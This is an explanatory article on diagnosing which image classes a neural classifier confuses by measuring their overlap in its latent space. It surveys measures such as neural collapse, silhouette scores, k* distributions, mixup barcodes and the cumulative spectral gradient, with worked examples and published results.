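# Diagnosing and reducing a classifier's confusion between similar classes from overlap in its latent space

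## What does it mean for two classes to mix in a classifier's latent space?

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures (the training data). Developers then test them on held-out data, which are pictures not used in training. The mistakes on held-out pictures tend to be concentrated in certain pairs of classes. For example, a network may often mistake cats for dogs but almost never mistake trucks for cats. One way to study these mistakes is to look at the list of numbers the network computes for each picture just before it picks a label. If the numbers for cats and dogs fall in the same places, the last step is unlikely to tell the two apart. Researchers have used this idea to build diagnostic tools, and training methods that aim to separate the classes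 most often confused. Both depend on what "the same places" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

### From a picture to a prediction

In the standard design described by Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, many layers turn a picture's list of pixel values, $x$, into another list of numbers, $h(x)$, called the picture's *embedding*. The embedding is a point in the *latent space*, which has one axis for each number in the embedding. A typical Swin Transformer, a common kind of image network, has a latent space with 1,536 axes when it is trained on the 1,000 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, according to Yousefzadeh (2023) in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*.

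The second part is much simpler. Each class $c$ has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and its score is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c .$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Training adjusts both parts of the network together, usually to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for the true class. With these scores, the loss is 0.13 if the picture shows a cat and 2.13 if it shows a dog.

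Because the scores are linear in the embedding, the boundary between two classes is flat. The cat and dog scores are equal wherever $(w_{cat} - w_{dog}) \cdot h + b_{cat} - b_{dog} = 0$, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 1,536. Only the embedding's position along the direction $w_{cat} - w_{dog}$ affects the comparison, so two embeddings can lie far apart perpendicular to it and still have the same difference between their cat and dog scores.

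A *confusion matrix* records how the predictions turn out. In the convention of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, a standard software routine, each row is a true class and each column a predicted class. Here is an invented example with 100 held-out pictures per class:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Dog | 11 | 88 | 1 |
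| Truck | 2 | 1 | 97 |

The classifier is right on 267 of 300 pictures, or 89%. Of its 33 errors, 28 are between cats and dogs, so cat and dog are a *confused pair*. It labels more cats as dogs than dogs as cats. The table doesn't show why these errors occur or where the 28 pictures lie in the latent space.

### Overlap as an integral

The usual definition of *class overlap* treats each class as a cloud of embeddings with a density, high where its pictures are common and low where they are rare. Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin (2019), in *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment*, take the smaller of the two densities at every point and add it up over the whole space:

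$$\text{overlap}(i,j) = \int \min\big(p_i(z),\, p_j(z)\big)\, dz .$$

The result is 0 when the clouds never share a point and 1 when they are identical. *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026) traces this quantity to Weitzman's overlap coefficient of 1970. It equals one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

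If pictures of the two classes arrive equally often, the lowest possible error is half the overlap integral. At any point $z$, the best possible rule picks the class with the higher density and is wrong when the picture came from the other class. This happens with density $\tfrac{1}{2}\min(p_i, p_j)$, and integrating over the space gives the result. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) sets out this identity.

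Suppose each picture is represented by one number, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for cats and mean 2 for dogs, both with variance 1. The two curves cross at 1, halfway between the means. To the right of 1, the cat curve is lower, and the area under it is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1, about 0.159. To the left of 1, the dog curve is lower, with the same area by symmetry. The overlap is the sum of these areas, about 0.317, and the lowest possible error for any classifier using only this number is half the overlap, about 0.159.

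The factor of one half holds only when the classes are equally common. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the general form, which weights each density by the frequency of its class. If nine in ten pictures show cats, the best boundary moves from 1 to about 2.1, and the lowest possible error falls to about 0.07. But the best rule now misclassifies 54% of dogs as cats, and fewer than 2% of cats as dogs. The overlap integral is still 0.317 because it doesn't depend on class frequencies, so classes with a symmetric overlap can still have a very lopsided confusion matrix.

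Branchaud-Charron and colleagues say that calculating the integral directly is prohibitively complicated in a space of many dimensions, so practical work relies on estimates and proxies. The bound also applies only to classifiers that take the embedding as input. The network can map two images that differ clearly in their pixels to the same point in the latent space, in which case the overlap there comes from the network. In other cases the pixels themselves don't determine the label, and the error is irreducible.

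### Mixed labels, mixed predictions and errors

The integral concerns true labels. It would be the same wherever the network's boundary happened to lie. Predictions depend on the boundary, and errors depend on both. People often run the three together, because a *mixed region*, a small neighbourhood that holds more than one class, can mean a mixture of true classes or a mixture of predicted ones. Ten neighbouring embeddings are enough to show how the three come apart:

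| True classes and position | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cats and 5 dogs, with the boundary between them | 5 cat, 5 dog | 0 |
| 5 cats and 5 dogs, all on the cat side | 10 cat | 5 |
| 10 cats, with the boundary running through them | 5 cat, 5 dog | 5 |
| 9 cats and 1 truck, all deep on the cat side | 10 cat | 1 |

Searching for mixed predictions requires no labels, but it would flag the harmless neighbourhood in the top row and miss the one below it, where half the predictions are wrong.

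Even extreme mixing by distance can be harmless if a linear boundary still separates the classes. If cats lie at the points (1, 0.1), (2, 0.1), (3, 0.1) and so on, and dogs lie directly beneath them at (1, −0.1), (2, −0.1), (3, −0.1) and so on, every cat's nearest neighbour is a dog 0.2 away, while the nearest other cat is 1 away. A classifier that copied the nearest neighbour's label would get every picture wrong, even though a linear boundary along the horizontal axis gets every picture right. The problem is the scale of the neighbourhood. A circle of radius 0.15 around any of these points would exclude the other class, but it would also exclude every other point of the same class. Real latent spaces could easily contain something similar if background or pose spread the embeddings widely along directions unrelated to the label.

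A classifier can also confuse two classes that don't overlap. If the dogs fill a small disc and the cats form a ring around it, with a gap between them, the overlap is zero and nearly every neighbourhood is pure, yet no straight line separates the two. Low overlap means that some rule could tell the classes apart, but the network's last step can only draw flat boundaries and may not be able to apply that rule.

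A truck's embedding can also sit in the middle of the cat cloud, far from any boundary, with a cat score of perhaps 9 against 2 for the nearest rival. Softmax turns that gap into a probability of 0.999 for the wrong class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, point out that networks can be confidently wrong, and that testers who examine the least confident predictions first will reach these cases late. Such a truck adds almost nothing to the measured overlap of cats and trucks, and moving the boundary far enough to classify it correctly would misclassify the cats around it.

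A classifier can also make errors where there is hardly any training data. Its flat boundaries divide the entire latent space, including regions far from any training picture. Yousefzadeh illustrates this with a test point that lies inside one class's partition, far from all of that class's training embeddings and close to the boundaries with two other classes. The linear step still assigns it a label. Because the point has no close neighbours, it isn't useful to describe its neighbourhood as mixed or pure.

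### Neural collapse, and why training data mislead

For a network trained in the usual way, measuring overlap on the training images can be almost uninformative, even though there are many of them and they are all labelled.

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. During this late phase they observed a pattern that they named *neural collapse*. It has four parts:

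- The training embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, move towards equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as such an arrangement allows. With $C$ classes the cosine of each angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- The weights $w_c$ line up with the class means.
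- The prediction comes to match the class whose mean is nearest.

When this arrangement is complete, every pair of classes looks like every other pair. Papyan and colleagues concluded that no two classes would be more prone to confusion than any other two. The training embeddings would have zero overlap for both cat and dog and cat and truck, so measuring overlap would not reveal a confused pair.

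The same networks still made many errors on test pictures. One of them, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), passed 99.9% accuracy on the training data but ended at 66.2% on the test data. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) compared how tightly training and test embeddings cluster by class. For each set, they divided the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall centre. For a ResNet-18 on the ten-class CIFAR-10, the training ratio fell towards zero, while the test ratio levelled off well above it. The test embeddings did not collapse on any of the five datasets they tried.

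There is good reason to expect this. If every new picture landed on the mean of its most probable class, the embedding would yield the best possible classifier, and Hui and colleagues' definition would require this even after training on ten examples. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, also calls the requirement infeasible.

Overlap that is meant to explain errors on new pictures has to be measured on held-out embeddings. Hui and colleagues trained the same network on five subsets of CIFAR-10, from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures. With more data, the test embeddings became tighter but the training embeddings became looser, so ranking the five networks by their training embeddings would have put them in exactly the wrong order. They acknowledge that this is partly because training stopped at a finite time, but every real training run does.

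Real networks come very close to the ideal on easy tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 experiments, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them was around $10^{-4}$ for the handwritten digits of MNIST but above 1 for a reduced ImageNet. Ordinary training schedules may also end too early for collapse to occur. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of steps on two image and two text datasets, where the training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other.

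Whether neural collapse emerges also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates a network's weights. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran more than 3,900 trainings with different optimisers. Collapse emerged with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the measure of within-class spread ended at 0.05 with SGD and 0.20 with AdamW. Classes still tightened a great deal with AdamW, where the measure fell by 97%. The class means made less progress towards even spacing, with their deviation from it falling by 32% with AdamW and 63% with SGD. This is a reason to check the parts of neural collapse separately, and Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, warns that a single ratio of spreads cannot establish it.

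Uneven spacing between class means matters most for confused pairs, and it grows with the number of classes. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos et al., 2026) measured the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. After ordinary cross-entropy training, it was 8.6 on CIFAR-10, where the ideal is 9, but only 57.1 on CIFAR-100, where the ideal is 99. The paper also introduced a loss that raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 99.0 on the training data. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.6%, so more than a quarter of the predictions were still wrong.

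## How can the mixing of classes be measured from neighbouring points?

The overlap integral requires the density of each class at every point of the latent space. In practice, people have a few dozen or a few hundred held-out embeddings per class, and the distances between them. Several measures can be computed from these alone, together with the true labels, which the integral also uses.

### Class means and the silhouette score

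The cheapest measure is the distance between two class means. It needs a scale, because multiplying every embedding by ten also multiplies the distance by ten. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, uses the Fisher ratio, which divides the squared distance by the spread within the classes:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_{cat} - \mu_{dog} \rVert^2}{v_{cat} + v_{dog}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a class mean and $v$ is the variance within a class, averaged over the axes. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that matches photographs of faces to diseases. For each disease, the paper divides the distance from the disease's mean to the nearest other class mean by the average distance of the disease's embeddings from that disease's mean.

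The silhouette score doesn't use means. For embedding $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of its class, and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other class. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

A silhouette score of 1 is usually taken to mean good separation, 0 overlap and −1 that the point is in the wrong group, as Rautenstrauch and Ohler explain in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*.

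Both measures go wrong when a class forms several clusters, as it may if one label covers several kinds of picture. Suppose the latent space is a line, with cats at −5.5, −5, −4.5, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and dogs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Every cat is at least 4 away from every dog, and every point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class. But both class means are 0, so the Fisher ratio is 0, just as it would be for two identical clouds. The cat at 5 is on average 6.2 from the other cats, because three of them are on the far side, but only 5 from the dogs, so its silhouette score is −0.19. All six cats have negative scores, and the average over the nine points is 0.15, which would normally suggest overlap.

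*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* also measures the share of points that lie closer to the wrong class's mean than to their own. In this example the share is 0 because the means coincide exactly. Moving the three dogs 0.1 to the right raises it to four in nine.

Rousseeuw designed the silhouette score in 1987 to help choose the number of clusters when an algorithm produces them. Such clusters tend to be compact, but groups defined by labels can have any shape. Rautenstrauch and Ohler study this problem in cell biology, where the classes are cell types. They simulated three very different layouts that all got 0.65 on a version of the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) simulated three concentric rings of 200 points each, and the score was highest when the rings were cut into 15 clusters.

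With many classes, the score also doesn't show which classes mix, because $b_i$ depends only on the nearest other class. A cat score near 0 could mean that cats mix with dogs alone, or with dogs, foxes and wolves. For a particular pair, it is better to calculate the score on those two classes only.

It helps to measure splitting and mixing separately. *HOLE* (2025), a visualisation tool, groups the embeddings into clusters, then calculates purity, the share of points that belong to the majority class of their cluster, and homogeneity, the share that lie in the cluster holding most of their class. In the nine-point example, with the three obvious clusters, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.67, because the cats are split across clusters but no cluster mixes classes. Both values depend on the scale of the clusters, which someone has to choose. If the grouping links everything within a distance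 of 4, all nine points fall in one cluster, so purity drops to 0.67 and homogeneity rises to 1.

### Counting neighbours

It is possible to skip the clustering and check each point's neighbours directly. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) does this for a model of atoms, using a formula that works equally well for pictures:

$$\text{neighbour purity} = \frac{\bar{p} - p_{chance}}{1 - p_{chance}}$$

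Here $\bar{p}$ is the average share of a point's $K$ nearest neighbours that have its label. The share expected by chance, $p_{chance}$, is the sum of the squared class frequencies. Correcting for chance matters when the classes differ in size. For example, if 90% of the pictures are cats, $p_{chance}$ is 0.82.

The same work also recalculates purity after whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that no direction dominates the distances. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs lay in two long parallel rows, whitening would widen the narrow gap between the rows until each cat's nearest neighbour was another cat.

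Neighbour purity still depends on $K$. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, avoid that choice by going down each point's list of neighbours until they reach one from another class. The rank of that neighbour is the point's *k\* value*. Here is an example on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 2.2 and class B at 2.9, 6 and 7.5:

| Class | Position | Neighbours up to the first from the other class | k\* value | Divided by class size |
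|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1, 2.2, 2.9 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0, 2.2, 2.9 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 6 | 7.5, 2.9, 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 7.5 | 6, 2.9, 2.2 | 3 | 1 |

The two k\* values of 1 show that the classes mix between 2.2 and 2.9. Neighbour purity for the same six points is 0.33 with $K=1$ and 0.5 with $K=2$.

In a class of $n$ points, the k\* value can't exceed $n$, because at most $n-1$ classmates can come before the first outsider. Dividing by $n$ gives every class the same maximum of 1. Kotyan and colleagues call the set of divided values for a class its k\* distribution, and summarise it by its mean $\mu$ and its skewness:

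$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k_i - \mu)^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k_i - \mu)^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

They distinguish three patterns, with cut-offs that they chose from observation:

- **Fractured** (skewness above 0.5): most values are low. Kotyan and colleagues interpret this as a class broken into small groups with other classes between them.
- **Overlapped** (between −0.5 and 0.5): the values are spread almost evenly. Some points lie near another class and others deep inside their own.
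- **Clustered** (below −0.5): most values are high, with a few low ones at the edge of the class.

In the example on the line, each class has a mean of 0.78 and a skewness of −0.71, so both would count as clustered, but three points are far too few for a reliable conclusion.

The names can mislead when classes overlap completely. Suppose two equally common classes are so mixed that each neighbour's class is a coin toss. The k\* value is then the number of tosses until the first tail, which has a skewness of about 2.1, so both classes would count as fractured. Something similar happened when Kotyan and colleagues added heavy noise to ImageNet pictures. The network's accuracy fell to 1.45%, and all 1,000 classes counted as fractured. Their mean k\* value was 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 pictures per class. It makes sense to check the mean before concluding that a class has split into separate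 groups.

A single stray point can also greatly reduce the mean k\* value. If 100 cats are evenly spaced on a line, far from every other class, their mean k\* value is 1. Adding one truck in the middle reduces it to 0.375, while the average share of cats among each cat's ten nearest neighbours only falls from 100% to 99%. The k\* value also doesn't record the outsider's class, so finding confused pairs requires keeping that label as well.

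### What k\* values show in trained networks

Kotyan and colleagues measured four networks on 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They used the space of class scores, one step after the embedding.

| Network | Accuracy | Fractured classes | Overlapped classes | Clustered classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 935 | 56 | 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6% | 865 | 104 | 31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 840 | 105 | 55 |
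| ViT | 81.1% | 604 | 153 | 243 |

The more accurate networks had fewer fractured classes. Within ResNet-50, accuracy averaged 75% on fractured classes, 94% on overlapped and 97% on clustered. But Kotyan and colleagues warn against treating the k\* distribution as an indicator of accuracy, because a classifier can classify several well-separated groups as accurately as one.

Their results on a smaller set of 16 broad classes support the warning. ResNet-50 fractured bicycles and dogs, with skewness of 2.60 and 2.88, but classified 97.5% and 95% of them correctly. Cars had a skewness of −0.17 and a lower accuracy of 93.75%. EfficientNet-B0 clustered the bicycles and classified 96.25% of them correctly, slightly fewer than ResNet-50.

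The pattern also changes from layer to layer. In the early and middle layers tested in ResNet-50, all 1,000 classes were fractured. At the embedding, 837 were fractured, 157 overlapped and 6 clustered. The final linear step, which produces the class scores, raised the number of fractured classes to 935. The choice of distance also matters, though less. Across four definitions of distance, the number of fractured classes at the class scores ranged from 901 to 949.

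Ranks can be compared across latent spaces with different numbers of axes, but they discard absolute distance, a limitation that Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. If class B in the example on the line moves 10 to the right, every k\* value becomes 3, and moving it another 1,000 changes nothing. The k\* values therefore don't distinguish a narrow gap that a small disturbance might close from a huge one.

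*Linking Robustness and Generalization* (Kotyan, Chen and Vargas, 2024), a follow-up, covered many more models, including CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. On most datasets, more accurate CLIP models had lower skewness. On some, including traffic signs and sketches of ImageNet objects, skewness hardly changed as accuracy improved. The paper attributes the accuracy gains on these datasets to better linear separation of the classes, which neighbour ranks do not always reflect.

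A nearest-neighbour score can rise while a classifier's accuracy falls. *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed* (2026) compared 12 configurations of a system that represents inputs by network weights with four others under pressure to cluster by class. The pressure raised a five-nearest-neighbour score from 23.8% to 25.7%, while the trained classifier's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 59.2%. The rise is small compared with the standard deviation of 3.9 points among the four configurations. The large gap between the score and the accuracy is more informative, because it shows that the trained classifier found a great deal of class information that the neighbour score did not capture.

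### Gaps and holes that fill early

Neighbour ranks also miss larger shapes, such as a ring of cat points around a disc of dog points. *Mixup Barcodes* (Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues, 2024; published at a computational geometry conference in 2026) proposes a measure for these shapes.

Start with the cats alone, and link any two that are within some distance of each other. As that distance grows, separate groups join up and the gaps between them close. A barcode records each gap as a bar, running from the distance at which the gap appears to the distance at which it closes. Then add the dogs as stepping stones and repeat. If a gap appears at distance $b$, closes at $d$ without the dogs and closes at $d'$ with them, its mixup percentage is

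$$\frac{d-d'}{d-b} .$$

In the nine-point example, the gap between the two groups of cats closes at 9 without the dogs and at 4 with them, so its mixup percentage is 56%. The four small gaps inside the groups don't change, so the average over all five gaps is 11%. Adding the cats to the dogs doesn't make any gap close earlier, so the measure is 0 in that direction. It is also 0 in both directions for classes A and B on the line, because neither class has a point between two points of the other, although the k\* values did show where those classes meet.

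An early closure can therefore mean that the classes overlap or that one class separates two parts of the other, and Wagner and colleagues give both interpretations. They apply the same method to loops and enclosed spaces. For example, if the cat points form a ring, the hole in it eventually closes as the links grow longer, and it closes sooner if there are dog points inside.

Two training runs of one small classifier illustrate why this might matter. Both reached almost perfect test accuracy, but in one of them a loop of points from one class had tightened around a few points from the other. The classifier from that run would probably misclassify new inputs in that region.

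Wagner and colleagues' main experiments used a simple five-layer network and three classes at a time. The network reached 99% test accuracy on handwritten zeros, ones and twos, and 76% on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds. They measured mixup on the test embeddings at every layer as training progressed. Mixup dropped quickly for the digits but stayed much higher for the photographs. At the last layer, mixup from gaps in the photographs fell at first and then levelled off, while mixup from loops stayed roughly constant.

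The two tasks differ in many ways besides mixup, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that mixup causes the errors. It also gives little evidence about large networks with hundreds of classes. Computation is one obstacle to larger tests, and the experiments on loops used only 500 points from the class under study and 100 from the others. Wagner and colleagues prove that removing some of the added points can't make mixup look larger, but the proof doesn't cover removing points from the class under study. They describe their work as limited to simple statistics on small data.

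They also calculated mixup for every pair of classes, but on raw pixels, so the values can't show which pairs a trained network mixes in its latent space. Fours and nines had the highest value among the digits, and cars and deer had the highest in CIFAR-10, at 0.09.

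## Does overlap in the latent space predict which classes are confused?

Overlap in the latent space might predict which datasets are harder to classify, or which pairs of classes a network will confuse. The strongest published correlations are for whole datasets, and they don't settle the question about pairs. A measure could correctly rate CIFAR-10 as harder than MNIST and still rank frogs and ships as more easily confused than cats and dogs.

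### Rating whole datasets

Branchaud-Charron and colleagues wanted to estimate how hard a dataset is before anyone trains a classifier on it. Their measure, the cumulative spectral gradient, therefore takes its embeddings from a different network. This is an autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them without using any labels. They reduce the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together, and then do the following:

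1. Sample $M$ pictures from each class (they used 100). At the embedding of each sampled cat, find the $k$ nearest dogs (they used 3) and the volume $V$ of the box that reaches them. The density of dogs at that point is roughly $k/(MV)$. If three of the 100 dogs lie in a box with an area of 0.5, the density is 0.06.
2. Average this density over the sampled cats. The result, $S_{cat,dog}$, estimates $\int p_{cat}(z)\, p_{dog}(z)\, dz$, a stand-in for the overlap integral that is much easier to sample. Doing this for all classes gives the class similarity matrix $S$.
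3. Compare the rows of $S$ using the Bray-Curtis formula, which gives 1 for identical rows:

$$W_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |S_{ic} - S_{jc}|}{\sum_c |S_{ic} + S_{jc}|}$$

4. Treat the classes as the nodes of a graph with edge weights $W_{ij}$, and calculate its Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of $W$. Sort the eigenvalues of $L$ from smallest to largest, $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_{C-1}$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Divide each gap $\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i$ by $C - i$, replace each result with the largest so far, and add them up.

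Suppose the rows of $S$ are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for cats, (0.4, 0.6, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 1) for trucks. The weight between cats and dogs is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.8$, and the other two weights are 0. The eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1.6. Two are zero because the graph has two unconnected parts, one containing cats and dogs and the other containing trucks. The scaled gaps are $0/3 = 0$ and $1.6/2 = 0.8$, so the measure is 0.8. If all three pairs had a weight of 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 0, 2.4 and 2.4, and the measure would double to 1.6.

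The final number can't identify which pair of classes is confused, because it would still be 0.8 if cats overlapped with trucks instead of dogs. Only the matrix $W$ contains information about pairs.

To check that the measure responds to overlap, Branchaud-Charron and colleagues swapped examples between the digit classes of MNIST, involving more and more classes. For this test they used raw pixels. They also trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on each version:

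| Digits mixed | Cumulative spectral gradient | AlexNet's error rate | Lowest possible error if the mixing is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.31 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.51 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Simple arithmetic explains the last column. If $m$ of the ten digits are completely mixed, a classifier can only guess among them and gets $(m-1)/10$ of all pictures wrong. AlexNet's error rates are very close to this, so nearly all the added error was irreducible. The measure clearly tracks this kind of overlap, but the experiment can't show whether the measure also tracks errors in ordinary datasets, where a better network might separate the classes.

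For that, Branchaud-Charron and colleagues used six real datasets with ten classes each:

| Dataset | Training pictures | Cumulative spectral gradient | AlexNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| notMNIST (letters in unusual fonts) | 18,700 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73,300 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
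| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 5,000 | 3.07 | 0.69 |
| CompCars (makes of car) | 6,000 | 2.93 | 0.70 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. With two other networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, it was 0.94 and 0.95. All three correlations rest on only six datasets, which form two groups, four easy and two hard. Among the four easy ones, the correlation with AlexNet's error is only 0.71, and CIFAR-10 has a lower value than SVHN even though its error is more than twice as high.

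The two hard datasets are also the smallest, which complicates the interpretation. When Branchaud-Charron and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 from 5,000 to 500 pictures per class, the measure rose from 1.10 to 2.59 and AlexNet's error rose from 0.18 to 0.42, even though classes such as cats and dogs were no more alike than before. This sensitivity to the amount of data is useful for predicting error, but it means the measure doesn't reflect class overlap alone.

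The correlation also depends heavily on the embedding. With raw pixels instead of the reduced embeddings, the correlation with AlexNet's error was 0.70. *Dataset Complexity Assessment Based on Cumulative Maximum Scaled Area Under Laplacian Spectrum* (Li, Togo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a variant that also accounts for the size of the eigenvalues. Its correlation with AlexNet's error was 0.97 when t-SNE reduced the pictures to three dimensions, but 0.51 with two. Li and colleagues also recalculated the correlations with each dataset removed in turn, using embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet. The correlations stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 for their variant and between 0.89 and 0.99 for the original measure. This suggests that no single outlier explains the high correlations, but removing one dataset always leaves at least one of the two hard ones. Li and colleagues also reused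 the six datasets and the published error rates, so their results don't show whether the correlations hold for other datasets.

Gul, Naim and Bhat (2025) reported less favourable results in *Evaluating Cumulative Spectral Gradient as a Complexity Measure*, which tested the measure on knowledge graphs, databases of facts such as "Paris is in France". The task was to fill in the last item, so each possible answer was a class. The measure depended heavily on the number of neighbours, whereas Branchaud-Charron and colleagues had found that varying this number from 1 to 11 made little difference to their correlations. Gul and colleagues also reported a mean correlation of −0.644 between the measure and the models' performance, and called it not meaningful. But −0.644 isn't negligible, and the original claim would predict a negative correlation, since higher performance scores were better. They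 had also simplified the formula, leaving out the Bray-Curtis step and using only the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Their results are a good reason to check the number of neighbours, but they are weak evidence against the original measure on images.

### Picking out pairs

Branchaud-Charron and colleagues compared $W$ for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet's confusion matrix and reported a strong correlation. The cat-dog and deer-bird pairs stood out in both. But they showed the matrices side by side and did not quantify the agreement, which is easy to overestimate by eye from the few darkest cells.

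$W$ can also link two classes that don't overlap. Suppose cats and dogs each overlap with foxes but not with each other, with rows (0.5, 0, 0.5) for cats and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for dogs. The Bray-Curtis formula gives them a weight of 0.5, only because both overlap with foxes. Checking $S$ as well would be a safer way to find confused pairs.

Their four tests with two classes address the question more directly, because each dataset has only one pair of classes to confuse. The tasks were to distinguish hot dogs from other food, chest X-rays with tuberculosis from those without, deer from dogs, and scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them. The correlation between overlap score and error was 0.995 for AlexNet, 0.86 for ResNet-50 and 0.89 for Xception. With only four points, the ResNet-50 and Xception correlations could easily be due to chance (p-values of 0.13 and 0.11). ResNet-50 also had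 a lower error rate on deer and dogs (2%) than on pedestrians (7%), although deer and dogs had the higher overlap score.

A much larger test of pairs came from software engineering. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, imagined a customer who receives a trained classifier and has only unlabelled pictures to test it with. Their tool, DeepInspect, groups the pictures by predicted class. For each class, it records how often each neuron is active, meaning that its output is above 0.5. The neuron-activation distance between classes $a$ and $b$ is

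$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_n \big(P(n \mid a) - P(n \mid b)\big)^2} ,$$

where $P(n \mid a)$ is the share of pictures in class $a$ that activate neuron $n$. With three neurons, cats might have shares of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), dogs (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and trucks (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The distance is then 0.14 between cats and dogs and 1.06 between cats and trucks, so the tool would expect confusion between cats and dogs.

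This tests whether classes with similar average activations are the ones the network confuses. It isn't quite a measure of overlap in the latent space, because it covers neurons from many layers (26,560 neurons in a ResNet-50) and ignores how each class's examples are spread around their average.

Tian and colleagues counted a pair as truly confused if its error rate, averaged over both directions, was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. The tool flagged pairs whose distance was more than one standard deviation below the mean. As a baseline, they used the distance between the two classes' weights in the last layer, an idea adapted from an earlier debugging method called MODE. They also compared both with random selection. The table gives the share of selected pairs that were truly confused:

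| Pairs selected | Neuron-activation distance | Distance between weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all flagged | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, closest 1% | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| ImageNet, all flagged | 5.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, closest 1% | 21% | 32% | 1.3% |

The tool did well on CIFAR-100, where it flagged 790 of the 4,950 pairs and found 72% of the truly confused ones, against 39% for the baseline. Of the 49 closest pairs, 39 were truly confused. On ImageNet, it flagged almost 74,000 pairs to find 62% of the confused ones, and the baseline's simple comparison of weights was clearly better among the closest 1%. Both methods were still far better than chance. Tian and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's complexity makes the distances less accurate.

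On three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small, deliberate disturbances, the tool always identified the pairs cat and dog, bird and deer, and car and truck. On COCO, where a photograph can have several labels, the network confused all 31 of the closest pairs, but this meant, for example, reporting a mouse when the photograph showed only a keyboard. The COCO distances also correlated strongly with how often two objects appeared together in the training photographs (the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.96). Someone could therefore have found many of these pairs by counting labels, without looking inside the network.

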